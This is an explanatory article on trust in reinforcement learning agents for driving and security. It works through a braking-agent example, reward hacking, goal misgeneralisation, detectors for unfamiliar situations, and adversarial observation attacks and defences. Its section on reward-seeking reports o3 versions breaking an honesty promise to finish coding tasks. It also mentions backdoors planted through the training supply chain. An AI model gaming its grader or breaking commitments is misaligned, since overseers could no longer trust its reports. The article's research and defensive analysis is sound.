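# Can the Decisions of Reinforcement Learning Agents Be Trusted in Safety-Critical and Security Uses?

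## Reinforcement learning agents and what it means to trust their decisions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program learns by trial and error which action to take in each situation. The program acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself so that its later actions bring in more reward. It is not given a list of right answers. Researchers call such a program an agent and everything outside it the environment. Sutton and Barto (2018) single out two features in the opening chapter of the standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*. The agent has to discover good actions by trying them, and an action can affect rewards that arrive much later.

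Reinforcement learning is now used well beyond games. Demontis, Pintor and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving*, list path planning, high-level driving decisions, and the detection of intruders and malware on computer networks. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, reports progress in robotics, healthcare and finance. Waymo, the driverless taxi company, has used reinforcement learning in developing its driving software. But Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, say deployment is still limited where mistakes have very serious consequences, because there are no rigorous guarantees about what the agents will do.

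### How a braking agent learns its job

Chae, Kang and colleagues (2017), in *Autonomous Braking System via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent entirely in simulation to make one decision, which is when a car should brake for a pedestrian at the kerb who may step into the road. A car that brakes too early stops for people who were only standing there, while one that brakes too late hits someone.

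The standard mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has five parts:

- The states. Here a state holds the car's speed and the pedestrian's position relative to the car, over the last five readings.
- The actions. The agent can leave the brake alone or slow the car at 2.9, 5.9 or 9.8 metres per second squared, and it chooses afresh every tenth of a second.
- The transition probabilities, meaning the chance of each possible next state given the current state and action. The agent never sees these numbers. It only experiences what the simulator does next.
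- The reward for each step.
- The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" means that the current state contains everything about the past that matters for what comes next. That is a good reason to include several readings in the state, since a single position does not show whether somebody is moving.

The designers have to invent the reward themselves. With their chosen constants filled in, Chae and colleagues used this one:

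reward = −(0.001 × d² + 0.1) × Δv − (0.01 × v² + 100) × C

Here d is the distance to the pedestrian in metres, Δv is the speed the car sheds in this step, and v is the car's speed. C is 1 in a collision and 0 otherwise, where a collision means coming within 3 metres of a crossing pedestrian. The first term penalises braking, more heavily when the pedestrian is far away, and the second penalises collisions. The agent is trained to maximise the return, which is the discounted sum of rewards over an episode, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is the discount factor. An episode is one encounter. It starts when the sensors detect the pedestrian and ends when the car stops, passes the pedestrian or hits them, or when the pedestrian reaches the other side.

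The policy is the rule that turns what the agent observes into an action. Here it is a neural network, a large adjustable formula that takes 15 numbers and outputs four, one for each brake setting. Each output estimates the return from choosing that setting now and the best settings afterwards. The policy picks the setting with the highest estimate. The estimates are useless early in training. At each update, the training program compares an estimate with the reward the agent received plus the discounted estimate for the next state, then adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce the difference.

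Collisions made up so few of the stored experiences that training never settled. Chae and colleagues added a second store, which they called the "trauma memory", to hold only collisions, and mixed ten of its entries with every 32 ordinary ones. Returns then levelled off after about 2,000 episodes.

An agent that has to crash to learn cannot reasonably be trained on a public road. Shao makes the same point about medical treatment and lending, where trial and error is costly, dangerous or infeasible. Such agents are therefore trained in simulators. To deploy a trained agent, engineers would normally freeze its weights and connect the network to real sensors and brakes.

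At that point the policy and its surroundings form a closed loop, in which each action changes what the agent observes next. This is the main difference from a classifier, such as a program that sorts photographs into cats and dogs, where mislabelling one photograph has no effect on the next. If the braking agent brakes too gently at 20 metres, it reaches 12 metres going faster than it should, perhaps faster than it ever did in training, and has to make its next decision from there. Marzari and colleagues warn that a policy can withstand small disturbances at every step and still end in an accident, because small errors compound over a long run. Checking decisions one at a time can therefore miss failures that build up over many steps.

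### Trust and trustworthiness

People's trust in the braking agent describes them rather than the agent. In *Trust in automation*, a review from human-factors research, which studies how people work with machines, Lee and See (2004) define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose. Reliance is the behaviour that may or may not follow from trust. Pilots trusted an autopilot and did not intervene even as it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. People can also trust machines too little. Some paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit. Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the machine can do, overtrust when it exceeds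 that, and distrust when it falls short.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* distinguishes trust from trustworthiness, which is a property of the thing trusted. It also points out that trust usually takes the three-part form "A trusts B to do X." For example, a person might reasonably trust the braking agent to stop for one adult crossing a straight street, but have no view about how it responds to a cyclist.

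*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "contract" for what a system is trusted to do, which people have to state explicitly and tie to a context. A system is trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of keeping it. Trust is warranted if it is caused by that trustworthiness, and the paper proposes a way to check: measure people's trust, secretly make the system worse (or better), and measure again. Suppose a fleet manager trusts a braking agent because its dashboard display looks good. If a poorer policy were put behind the same display, the manager's confidence would not change, so it was never warranted, even if the original policy was excellent. Warranted trust is closely related to calibrated trust, in which a person's confidence matches the machine's ability, and some writers use the terms interchangeably. But confidence can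 match ability by luck, and then nothing keeps the two matched after a software update.

Philosophers disagree about whether "trust" is the right word for machines. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, describe the common view that trust is reliance plus some extra factor, such as goodwill or commitment. In that sense, a car that fails to start hasn't let anyone down. Ferrario (2026), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, finds the dispute unresolved and proposes to start from reliance instead. The dispute makes little difference to someone deciding whether to connect a policy to a car's brakes, who needs to know how reliable the policy is, and at what, on either view.

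### A claim that evidence can support or refute

The claim that an agent is safe is too vague to test unless it specifies the operating domain, the threat model, the harm, and an upper limit on the chance of that harm.

The operating domain is the set of conditions under which the system is meant to work, such as roads, speeds, weather or markets. For the braking agent it might be a straight urban road, a speed between 10 and 60 km/h, and a single pedestrian who steps out when the car is at least 1.5 seconds away. How safe the policy appears depends heavily on where that time limit is set. Chae and colleagues ran 10,000 trials at each time setting they tested. They recorded no collisions at any setting from 1.5 to 3.9 seconds, a 0.74% collision rate at 1.3 seconds and a 61% rate at 0.9 seconds. They attribute the collisions to the car travelling too fast for even full braking to stop it in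 time.

The threat model specifies what an attacker can see, change and know. An attacker who can stand at the roadside in odd clothing poses a different problem from one who can alter the sensor readings inside the car, or who had access to the training computer. A claim with no threat model usually rests on an unstated assumption that nobody is trying to cause a crash. If there is an attacker, the claimed number has to hold for the worst attack the threat model allows. An average over attacks would mean little, because attackers do not pick their methods at random.

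The number needs a unit (per decision, per encounter, per hour) and enough evidence to support it. An agent that collides once in every 3,300 encounters would still complete 10,000 trials without a collision about 5% of the time. At the usual 95% level of confidence, the 10,000 collision-free trials at any one setting therefore cannot show that the collision rate is much lower than one in 3,300. The trials also used simulated pedestrians. Jacovi and colleagues argue that trust built on observed behaviour is trust in the evaluation scheme, and that it is warranted only if the test cases resemble those the system will meet in use. Engineers set out the claim, evidence and assumptions in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use.

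### Why a high average return does not settle it

Developers usually report an agent's performance as its average return, which training tries to increase, but this average is a poor guide to rare disasters. Under the braking reward, an agent loses 0.5 points for slowing by one metre per second when the pedestrian is 20 metres away, and 0.46 points at 19 metres. It loses a little over 100 points for a collision, so one extra collision in every 10,000 episodes lowers the average by only about 0.01 (ignoring the discount). An agent that brakes a metre later can therefore score better on average while hitting more people.

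A much larger penalty could discourage collisions, but *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2016) points out that an objective built on expected reward cannot ensure safety without a serious increase in variance. Roughly, if a collision has probability p and penalty L, it lowers the average return by pL and adds about pL² to the variance. For a one-in-a-million collision to lower the average by one point, L has to be a million, which makes the variance about a million too. It would then take around a million episodes for the random error in the measured average to shrink to the size of the effect.

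Small probabilities also add up faster than intuition suggests. The braking agent makes ten decisions a second, or 36,000 an hour. Suppose each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being a fatal choice. The chance of at least one in an hour is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^36,000 ≈ 0.035

or about 3.5%. After ten hours it is about 30%. To get the hourly figure down to one in a million, the chance per decision would have to be roughly one in 36 billion.

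Real decisions are not independent. Observations a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, so bad choices tend to cluster, and for the same average rate per decision, this lowers the chance of an hour with at least one bad choice. That chance can never exceed 3.6%, which is 36,000 times one in a million. The one-in-a-million figure is a more problematic assumption than independence. It has to describe the states that the policy reaches once deployed, and a rate measured in other states may be badly off.

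Random testing is a slow way to find rare failures. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, point out that showing a failure rate is below ε takes at least 1/ε episodes. One of their agents controlled a simulated humanoid body that had to stay standing. After 300,000 episodes of training, it fell about once in every 110,000 episodes. At that rate, a test of 10,000 episodes would show no falls about nine times in ten, giving the "false sense of safety" they warn of. They found failures much faster by starting tests from positions that a second network, trained on the failures of earlier versions of the agent, rated as risky. For the median agent, this method found a fall in 33 episodes, compared with about 110,000 for random testing. Targeted tests can therefore sometimes find rare failures quickly, but an agent's average return doesn't help testers choose where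 to look.

### Where decisions can go wrong

The reward should be checked first, because the agent will pursue whatever it actually measures. In their chapter on Markov decision processes, Sutton and Barto give the example of a chess program that earns reward for capturing pieces and may learn to capture them even when doing so loses the game. The braking reward has a subtler flaw. Chae and colleagues made the collision penalty grow with speed to reflect the worse injuries, but with their constants the penalty is about 103 points at 60 km/h and about 100 at 10 km/h. That difference is too small for how much worse the injuries are at the higher speed.

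The simulator is another weak point. Its pedestrians either crossed or stood still, and a policy trained only on those two behaviors has learned nothing about people who stop halfway and turn back. The observations are also a weak point because, as Demontis and colleagues note, what an agent perceives through its sensors may differ from the true state of the environment. Ordinary noise or an attacker can cause the difference, and the attacker may need to change very little.

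A reinforcement learning agent may share the road, the market or the network with other agents, some of which break the rules. Demontis and colleagues mention drivers who run red lights. An opponent could also study a particular policy and look for legal moves that make it fail.

The training supply chain is the hardest part to inspect from outside. Few teams build everything themselves, and simulators, recorded data, software libraries and pretrained networks can all come from other people. Some of the attacks that Demontis and colleagues catalogue make an agent learn a policy the attacker chose, or plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that stays hidden until a chosen signal appears. The braking agent could have such a backdoor and still record no collisions in 10,000 trials at each setting from 1.5 to 3.9 seconds, if the signal never appeared in the tests.

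## Failures that need no attacker

Even without an attacker, a policy can cause an accident if its reward was flawed, its simulator was inaccurate, or it meets a situation that never came up in training.

### Wrong rewards and wrongly learned goals

Reward hacking is when an agent earns a high return by exploiting a gap between the reward its designers wrote and the outcome they wanted. For example, a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces can earn a high return and still lose the game.

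*Can you trust your Agent?* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2024) measured a danger that an agent's reward left out. A simulated robot arm was trained to pick up a box from a table and move it to a target position. The arm lost one point for every time step until the box arrived, and the reward included nothing about how it got there. The researchers separately counted dangerous drops, in which the box fell to the floor, or onto the table from more than 10 centimetres up. Under training conditions, the arm succeeded in 99 of 100 episodes and had no dangerous drops. The researchers then made the box 20 times heavier, without retraining the arm. It still succeeded in 82 episodes, but 30 episodes included a dangerous drop. Since only 18 episodes failed, at least 12 of the 30 episodes with dangerous drops counted as successes.

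The arm had not learned to drop boxes, so this isn't quite reward hacking. But hacking could start here if throwing a box got it to the target one step sooner than carrying it, because throwing would then score one point more and training would favour it.

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall a famous case in which an agent in a video game was rewarded for collecting a coin, exactly as its designers intended. The agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin, because the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level in training and both behaviours earned the same return.

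Calculating the reward for a failed episode can distinguish the two problems. If the reward is high, the reward function is missing something. If it is low, as it would be for an agent that runs past a coin someone has moved, the reward function was right but the policy learned something else. The repairs also differ, since rewriting the reward function would not help the coin agent, which needed training levels with the coin in different places.

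### Constrained reinforcement learning

The obvious repair for a reward that omits safety is to add a penalty, but then the designers have to decide how many points of performance a collision is worth. Constrained reinforcement learning avoids this by keeping a separate count of harm, called the cost. The algorithm maximises return while the expected total cost per episode stays within a budget, d:

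maximise E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …] subject to E[c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + …] ≤ d

Here E is the average over episodes, and c₁, c₂ and so on are the costs at each step. Because the budget applies to an average, a policy can stay within it and still fail catastrophically on rare runs, as Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*.

Suppose a near miss costs 1, a collision costs 1,000, and the budget is an average of 1 per episode. A cautious policy has one near miss in every episode and never hits anyone. A reckless policy has no near misses but hits someone in one episode out of 1,000, or about 1,000 people over a million episodes. Both policies have an average cost of exactly 1, so both are within budget. If the reckless policy earns a slightly higher return, perhaps because it brakes later, the algorithm should prefer it.

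The algorithm also has to estimate the average cost from a limited number of episodes, and a small batch will usually miss a collision this rare. The reckless policy's measured cost would then be zero, so the policy would appear to be well within its budget.

Some methods replace the average with a measure of the worst episodes, such as conditional value-at-risk, which can be the average cost of the worst 1%. The reckless policy would fail this test because the worst ten of its 1,000 episodes would include one collision and average 100, far over a budget of 1. But a policy that hits someone once in 100,000 episodes would pass, because its worst 1,000 episodes average exactly 1, so the measure makes the tolerated disasters rarer without ruling them out. By contrast, Oh and colleagues require the probability of catastrophic failure to be exactly zero, and enforce this with a safety filter that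 replaces unsafe actions at runtime.

A further problem would remain even if the budget were perfectly chosen. Haider and colleagues note that researchers almost always evaluate these methods in the environment where they trained the agent. A policy that stays within its budget in a simulator may exceed it on the road.

### When the simulator differs from the world

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "reality gap" for the difference between an agent's performance in simulation and in the real world. For example, the braking agent's strongest setting stops a simulated car travelling at 60 km/h in 14.2 metres. If the real road allows only 80% of that deceleration, the car needs 17.7 metres, and it would still be travelling at 27 km/h at the point where the simulated car had stopped. The reward penalises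 early braking, so training pushes the policy to leave little distance to spare.

Training in a simulator reinforces whatever behaviour scores well, including behaviour that relies on the simulator's mistakes. Errors that make the agent too bold and errors that make it too timid therefore cannot be relied on to cancel out. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in learned simulators, which predict the consequences of actions from data. Errors build up over a long simulated run, and optimisation can favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically.

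Suppose an agent uses a simulator to compare 100 equally good plans. The simulator's estimate of each plan has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one point. The errors average zero across all the plans, but the agent picks the plan with the highest estimate, and that estimate will be about 2.5 points too high on average. The same arithmetic applies to a simulator that engineers built by hand from the laws of physics.

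Hand-built simulators do have one advantage for safety work. Wang and colleagues note that they may come with explicit assumptions about when they are valid, whereas a learned simulator depends on its data and on how well it generalises. An engineer can measure a road's friction and compare it with the value in the code. It's much harder to find out what a learned simulator has absorbed about friction, and its pictures may look realistic while its physics is wrong. (A simulator that someone has tampered with is a different problem, since its errors are deliberate.)

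A common response is to train the agent under many variations of the simulator, including some that another program selects because they are hard for the agent. These methods, which Schott and colleagues survey, can make a policy less sensitive to changes in friction, weight or sensor noise, but only within the range the designers allowed for.

### Detecting unfamiliar situations

A policy network outputs an action for any input and usually gives no sign that the input is unfamiliar. Engineers can add an out-of-distribution detector, a separate program that triggers a fallback, such as stopping, when the situation differs too much from training.

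It is less clear what "differs too much" should mean. Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, say that earlier studies had not agreed on a definition. Almost every exact combination of positions and speeds is new, so a detector that raised an alarm at anything new would never stop. Haider and colleagues tested three detectors that each measured similarity differently:

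- A nearest-neighbour detector compared each state with the closest one in a set of ordinary runs.
- A sequence model predicted the next several states and raised an alarm when the prediction was poor.
- A probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM), which is a group of neural networks, predicted the next state from the current state and the action.

The researchers tested the arm under five changes, for 100 episodes each. For every dangerous drop, they replayed the episode and froze the arm at earlier and earlier steps until the drop no longer happened. This gave the last moment when an alarm would have been useful.

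| Change | Successes out of 100 | Episodes with a dangerous drop | Drops that freezing could prevent | PEDM alarm in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 14 | 52 | 51 | 98% |
| Box 20 times heavier | 82 | 30 | 30 | 43% |
| Sphere instead of a box | 56 | 36 | 32 | 81% |
| Box starts near the table's edge | 89 | 12 | 11 | 75% |
| Box moves | 44 | 68 | 27 | 29% |

All three detectors did well on the usual measure, AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen step from a changed run gets a higher alarm score than one from an ordinary run. They averaged 0.89 or 0.90, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But when the researchers set a fixed alarm threshold and checked whether the alarm came in time to prevent a drop, the average detection rates were only 52%, 55% and 65%, with false alarm rates between 81% and 85%.

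The researchers had set the threshold so that only 1% of data from ordinary runs would trigger an alarm. Many of those false alarms therefore probably reflected a real change, but one that wasn't about to cause an accident. The opposite problem arose with the heavy box, which looks ordinary until the arm lifts it. The nearest-neighbour detector, which ignores how things move, gave a timely alarm for only 10% of the drops. It did best when the box started near the edge of the table, because that is visible in a single state.

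It is harder to say whether safety improved, since this was a replay analysis. Freezing the arm early enough would have prevented 151 of the 198 drops, and the detectors would have triggered in time for some of these. But they would also have frozen the arm in most of the cases where it was doing no harm. Freezing is a fairly safe fallback for a robot arm at a table, whereas a car at 60 km/h needs a fallback that can drive.

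Newer detectors are better, though researchers have mostly tested them on detection alone. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, compared eight detectors on a policy that lands a simulated spacecraft, introducing nine kinds of fault a third of the way through each run. They also corrected a flaw in earlier tests. Alarm scores can drift upwards during a normal run, so a detector can appear to have found a fault when its score has only risen with time. Comparing each score with one from a fault-free run at the same time step cut one detector's AUROC from 0.90 to 0.54.

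The best detector for each fault scored 0.999 for random sensor noise, but only 0.70 for delayed observations and 0.64 for a fault that altered the effect of one particular action. Small changes were also hard to detect. When the researchers altered how far the spacecraft moved at each step, PEDM scored 0.93 at the strongest setting in their example and 0.61 at the mildest. A detector may therefore miss a slightly inaccurate simulator.

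A detector with a high AUROC could still raise its alarm late. PEDM had the highest average AUROC across the nine faults, at 0.87, but its alarm came an average of 272 steps after the fault began, out of a possible 334. Its threshold was the highest score it had given to any of the ordinary data held out for calibration, so it rarely triggered early. A lower threshold would trigger sooner but produce more false alarms.

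In November 2026 the same researchers reported a larger comparison in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026). They tested 15 detectors on six simulated tasks, with ten separately trained policies for each. Their new detector measures how well each change of state fits the action taken, compares that with what is normal at the same point in a run, and averages the result over 20 steps. It had the highest AUROC, 0.958. With a threshold that caught 95% of faulty steps, it wrongly flagged 12.8% of normal ones.

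These figures cover only the four kinds of fault that the researchers could produce at controlled strengths in all six tasks. They exclude delayed observations and action-dependent faults, the two hardest in the earlier study. The false alarm rate of 12.8% is also still high for continuous use. At ten decisions a second, it comes to about 4,600 flagged steps in an hour of normal driving, although these would tend to come in clusters. Neither of the 2026 comparisons measured whether an alarm followed by a fallback reduced accidents, so there is still little evidence that detection makes agents safer.

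### Language models that seek reward

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models, where an automated grader scores the model's answers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. They trained some copies of each version on invented documents describing a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and other copies on documents describing a grader that rewarded honesty. The models then had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest and breaking it to finish a coding task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% if it had learned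 that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version the figures were 40% and 24%, which suggests that more training had made the model more sensitive to the grader. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make such traits more common.

The braking policy takes in 15 numbers about a car and a pedestrian and has no apparent way to represent a grader. It therefore cannot be a reward-seeker in this sense, and the o3 percentages do not indicate how often it will fail. The more general lesson, that several different rules can produce good behaviour in training, does apply to control policies, as the coin agent showed. Traits can also spread without being rewarded directly. In an experiment in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a trait became more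 common in a very simple policy, a finite table, because it was correlated with good actions, even though the reward function did not include it. A driving policy could pick up a habit in the same way that might be harmless in the simulator but dangerous on a real road.

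## Attacks that alter what the agent observes

An attacker who can interfere with an agent's sensors, or with the data passing from them to the policy, can deliberately cause failures. In an observation attack, the attacker makes a bounded change, called a perturbation, to what the agent observes, without changing the world. For example, a driving policy may not brake if the perturbation makes the car ahead appear farther away than it is.

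### How a small error changes a decision

Take a policy much simpler than a neural network, which brakes when

2 × speed − 1.5 × gap > 0

The gap is the distance to the car ahead, and speed and gap are both scaled from 0 to 1. At a speed of 0.6 and a gap of 0.7, the score is 2 × 0.6 − 1.5 × 0.7 = 0.15, so the car brakes. To stop it from braking, an attacker has to lower the score by 0.15. Understating the speed by e lowers the score by 2e, and overstating the gap by e lowers it by another 1.5e, so an error slightly above 0.15 ÷ 3.5 ≈ 0.043 in both readings is enough.

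Random errors of a similar size do much less harm. If each reading had an independent error, equally likely to be anywhere between −0.05 and 0.05, the policy would fail to brake about 1% of the time. An attacker with the same limits can make it fail every time. The difference grows with the number of inputs. A policy that plays Atari video games typically takes in four images of 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. If the output were a weighted sum of these numbers with weights of equal size, changing every number in the harmful direction would move the output 168 times as far as random changes of the same size typically would.

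The attacker in this example is still limited, because the score rises as the car gets closer. At a steady speed of 0.6, the policy normally brakes once the gap falls below 0.8. An attacker who can alter each reading by 0.05 can delay braking only until the gap is about 0.68. Whether the delay causes a crash depends on how much room the policy leaves.

### The state-adversarial MDP

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, formalised this kind of attack as a state-adversarial MDP. It is an ordinary MDP with one addition, a set B(s) of observations that the attacker may substitute when the true state is s. In the braking example, B(s) could contain every pair of readings within 0.05 of the true ones. Each step then goes as follows:

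1. The world is in state s.
2. The attacker picks an observation ŝ from B(s).
3. The policy chooses an action a based on ŝ.
4. The world moves from s, not ŝ, to the next state s′, and the agent receives its reward r.

The model does not cover attacks that change the world itself, such as making a road slippery or placing misleading orders in a market. It also differs from the usual model of a noisy sensor, which gives each error a fixed probability and so cannot represent an attacker who always picks the worst error.

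Once the policy is frozen, the attacker can treat it as part of the environment. The attacker then faces an MDP too, with the same states. Its actions are the observations in B(s), and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. The agent's expected return under the best possible attack, V(s), satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of E[r + γV(s′)]

Zhang and colleagues proved that applying this equation repeatedly converges to the correct values. An analyst could therefore calculate the best attack exactly for a small problem, while an attacker facing a large one can train an attacking agent with standard reinforcement learning algorithms. The γV(s′) term matters because a perturbation that does less harm now might be the better attack overall if it steers the agent somewhere more dangerous.

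The defender's problem is harder. An ordinary MDP with finitely many states and actions always has a deterministic policy that is best in every state, but Zhang and colleagues showed that this is not guaranteed when an attacker can alter the agent's observations. In their three-state example, the policy that is optimal without an attack gets no reward, because the attacker can always make the agent mistake one state for another. A policy that acts at random still gets some reward, since its actions don't depend on the observations. They also proved that if the agent acts only on its current observation, there may be no policy, deterministic or random, that is best in every state. Protecting the agent in one state can mean accepting a lower return in another, so designers may have to decide which states matter most.

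The loss in return also has an upper limit of α × D, where D is the largest change in the policy's action probabilities that any allowed perturbation can cause. The constant α is 2[1 + γ/(1−γ)²] times the largest possible reward. With γ = 0.99, α is nearly 20,000 times the largest reward, but the return cannot fall by more than 200 times the largest reward. The limit is therefore informative only if D is below about 1%. This guarantee is weak, but it gives training a useful target, which is to keep the policy's action probabilities steady across B(s).

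### From Atari games to driving simulators

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, described their work as the first to attack trained policies by altering what they observe. They used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which came from research on image classifiers. It calculates whether raising or lowering each input would make the policy's preferred action less likely, then moves every input a small distance in that direction. They tested it on policies trained with three algorithms to play four Atari games. Changing each pixel's brightness by 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, often cut the average return by half or more.

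That change is smaller than one brightness level in an 8-bit image, which is about 0.004, so storing the altered image in that format would erase the change. An attacker would have to alter the pixel values inside the computer, after the camera had captured the image. A second version of the attack changed a few pixels by a large amount. In Pong, it drew a fake ball below the real one.

In these white-box attacks, the attacker had the policy's weights. Huang and colleagues also tried black-box attacks, in which the attacker trained a separate policy on the same game and used it to calculate the perturbations. These did less damage, but in most games they still lowered the return significantly, even when the two policies came from different training algorithms. Keeping the weights secret therefore protects the agent only partly if an attacker can get the simulator.

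According to Zhang and colleagues, Lin and colleagues later attacked agents at only some time steps and planned perturbations that lured the agent to a chosen state. In Zhang and colleagues' own experiments, an agent's apparent robustness depended heavily on the attack used. Their policy for a simulated hopping robot had an average return of 3,168 without an attack and 2,915 with random perturbations. An existing attack, guided by the value estimates learned in training, reduced the average return to 1,799. The strongest attack reduced it to 734 by combining two new methods, one that searches for the largest change in action and another that first learns how good each action is from the frozen policy's behaviour.

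Three recent papers tested attacks on driving policies, all in simulators. *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach* (Mohan, Rößle and colleagues, 2025) used FGSM at every step. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trained an attacker to choose when to strike and what acceleration to cause, then used the policy's weights to find a perturbation that would produce that acceleration. The attack in *STA* (Xiong and Chang, November 2026) only delays real data and adds no false data. DQN, PPO and SAC in the table are common training algorithms.

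| Test | Attacker's access and limits | Policy | Collisions without attack | Collisions under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohan and colleagues, motorway | Has weights, alters every observation | DQN | 3% | 50% |
| Mohan and colleagues, merging | Has weights, alters every observation | DQN | 1% | 69% |
| Wei and colleagues, left turn across traffic | Has weights, alters up to 5 of 30 observations by up to 0.03 | PPO | 0% | 82% |
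| Xiong and Chang, dense town traffic | Knows actions but not weights, delays up to 30 of 50 observations | PPO | 6.8% | 35.6% |
| Xiong and Chang, dense town traffic | Same | SAC | 2.8% | 18.2% |
| Xiong and Chang, dense town traffic | Same, but can delay only images | Vision-language policy | 2% | 62% |

The increase within each row is far too large to be due to chance, but the rows cannot be used to rank the policies or the attacks because the roads, simulators and limits all differ.

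Xiong and Chang call their method a split temporal adversary because at each step it decides separately whether to attack and which input to delay. It can replace either the current camera image or the current readings of speed and planned route with those from ten steps earlier. Every reading is genuine, so a check on one sensor at a time might find nothing wrong, but the inputs no longer describe the same moment. Systems that combine sensors usually match readings by their timestamps, which an attacker may be able to falsify.

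The timing of the delays mattered a great deal. Delaying one randomly chosen input at random moments left the PPO policy with a 4% collision rate, no worse than with no attack. Delaying both inputs at random moments raised the rate to 12%, a third of the rate under the trained attacker.

The attacker needed more access than a reader might expect from the label "black-box". At every step, it used the action that the policy would have taken given the unaltered observation, before giving the policy an altered one. In practice, that would probably require a copy of the policy or a way to query it twice per step. The attacker also trained for 800,000 steps against the frozen policy. It typically used around 24 to 27 delays in an episode of at most 50 steps.

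Much less evidence comes from physical hardware. Huang and colleagues suggested that paint on a road might confuse a car's lane-following policy, but did not test this. Mohan and colleagues cite earlier attacks on the sensors of autonomous robots, and stickers that made a vision system misread stop signs. Wei and colleagues describe a visual patch designed to steer a car towards a state the attacker chooses. Neither paper gives a failure rate for a real vehicle, and Xiong and Chang leave tests on real vehicles to future work. The collision rates in the table therefore show what such attackers could do once they had access, but not how easily they could get it.

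### Defences and what they cost

The most direct defence is adversarial training, in which the agent trains while under attack. Early versions worked badly. Zhang and colleagues compared them with their own method, regularisation, which penalises the agent during training for the largest change in action that any perturbation in B(s) could cause. In Pong, the attacker could change each pixel by one brightness level. Scores run from −21 (losing every point) to 21 (winning every point).

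| Training method | Pong, no attack | Pong, attacked | Hopping robot, no attack | Hopping robot, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21 | −21 | 3,168 | 734 |
| Adversarial, half of steps attacked | 10.1 | −21 | 174 | 42 |
| Regularised | 21 | 21 | 3,704 | 1,224 |

Adversarial training made the agents worse at their tasks and did not protect them. One likely reason is that the attacks disrupted the agents before they had learned to play. Regularisation did not reduce normal performance here, and sometimes improved it. However, adaptive attackers, which used the defended policy's own weights, still cut the hopping robot's return by two-thirds. The worst-case return could be lower still, because these attacks only approximate the strongest possible attack.

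Mohan and colleagues cleaned the agent's observations without changing its policy. They passed each observation through three filters and averaged the results. One filter added random noise, another was a small neural network trained to reconstruct normal observations, and the third kept only the main patterns found in normal data. During attacks, the ensemble cut the collision rate from 50% to 9% on the motorway and from 69% to 2% when merging. With any single filter, the rate was about 25% on the motorway and 39% when merging.

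However, the attacker calculated its perturbations for the policy without the filters. An adaptive attacker could account for the filters, since the same gradient method works through all three if the attacker averages over the random noise. The ensemble's 9% and 2% therefore apply only to an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. Mohan and colleagues also did not report a run with the filters on and no attack, so it is unknown how much the filters impair normal driving.

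In January 2026, Wei and colleagues described a form of adversarial training they call criticality-aware. They limit the attacker to a few strikes per episode and reward it only for causing safety failures such as collisions, so it learns to strike at safety-critical moments. The driving agent stores attacked and normal experiences separately and learns from equal numbers of each. A constraint also limits how much the agent's choice of action may change under attack. The table gives collision rates for this method, ordinary PPO, and a version of SAC with a safety constraint.

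| Largest perturbation | PPO | SAC with safety constraint | Criticality-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 3.7% | 0% |
| 0.03 | 82.2% | 31.8% | 3.7% |
| 0.05 | 87.3% | 50.5% | 4.4% |
| 0.07 | 90.0% | 61.3% | 38.7% |

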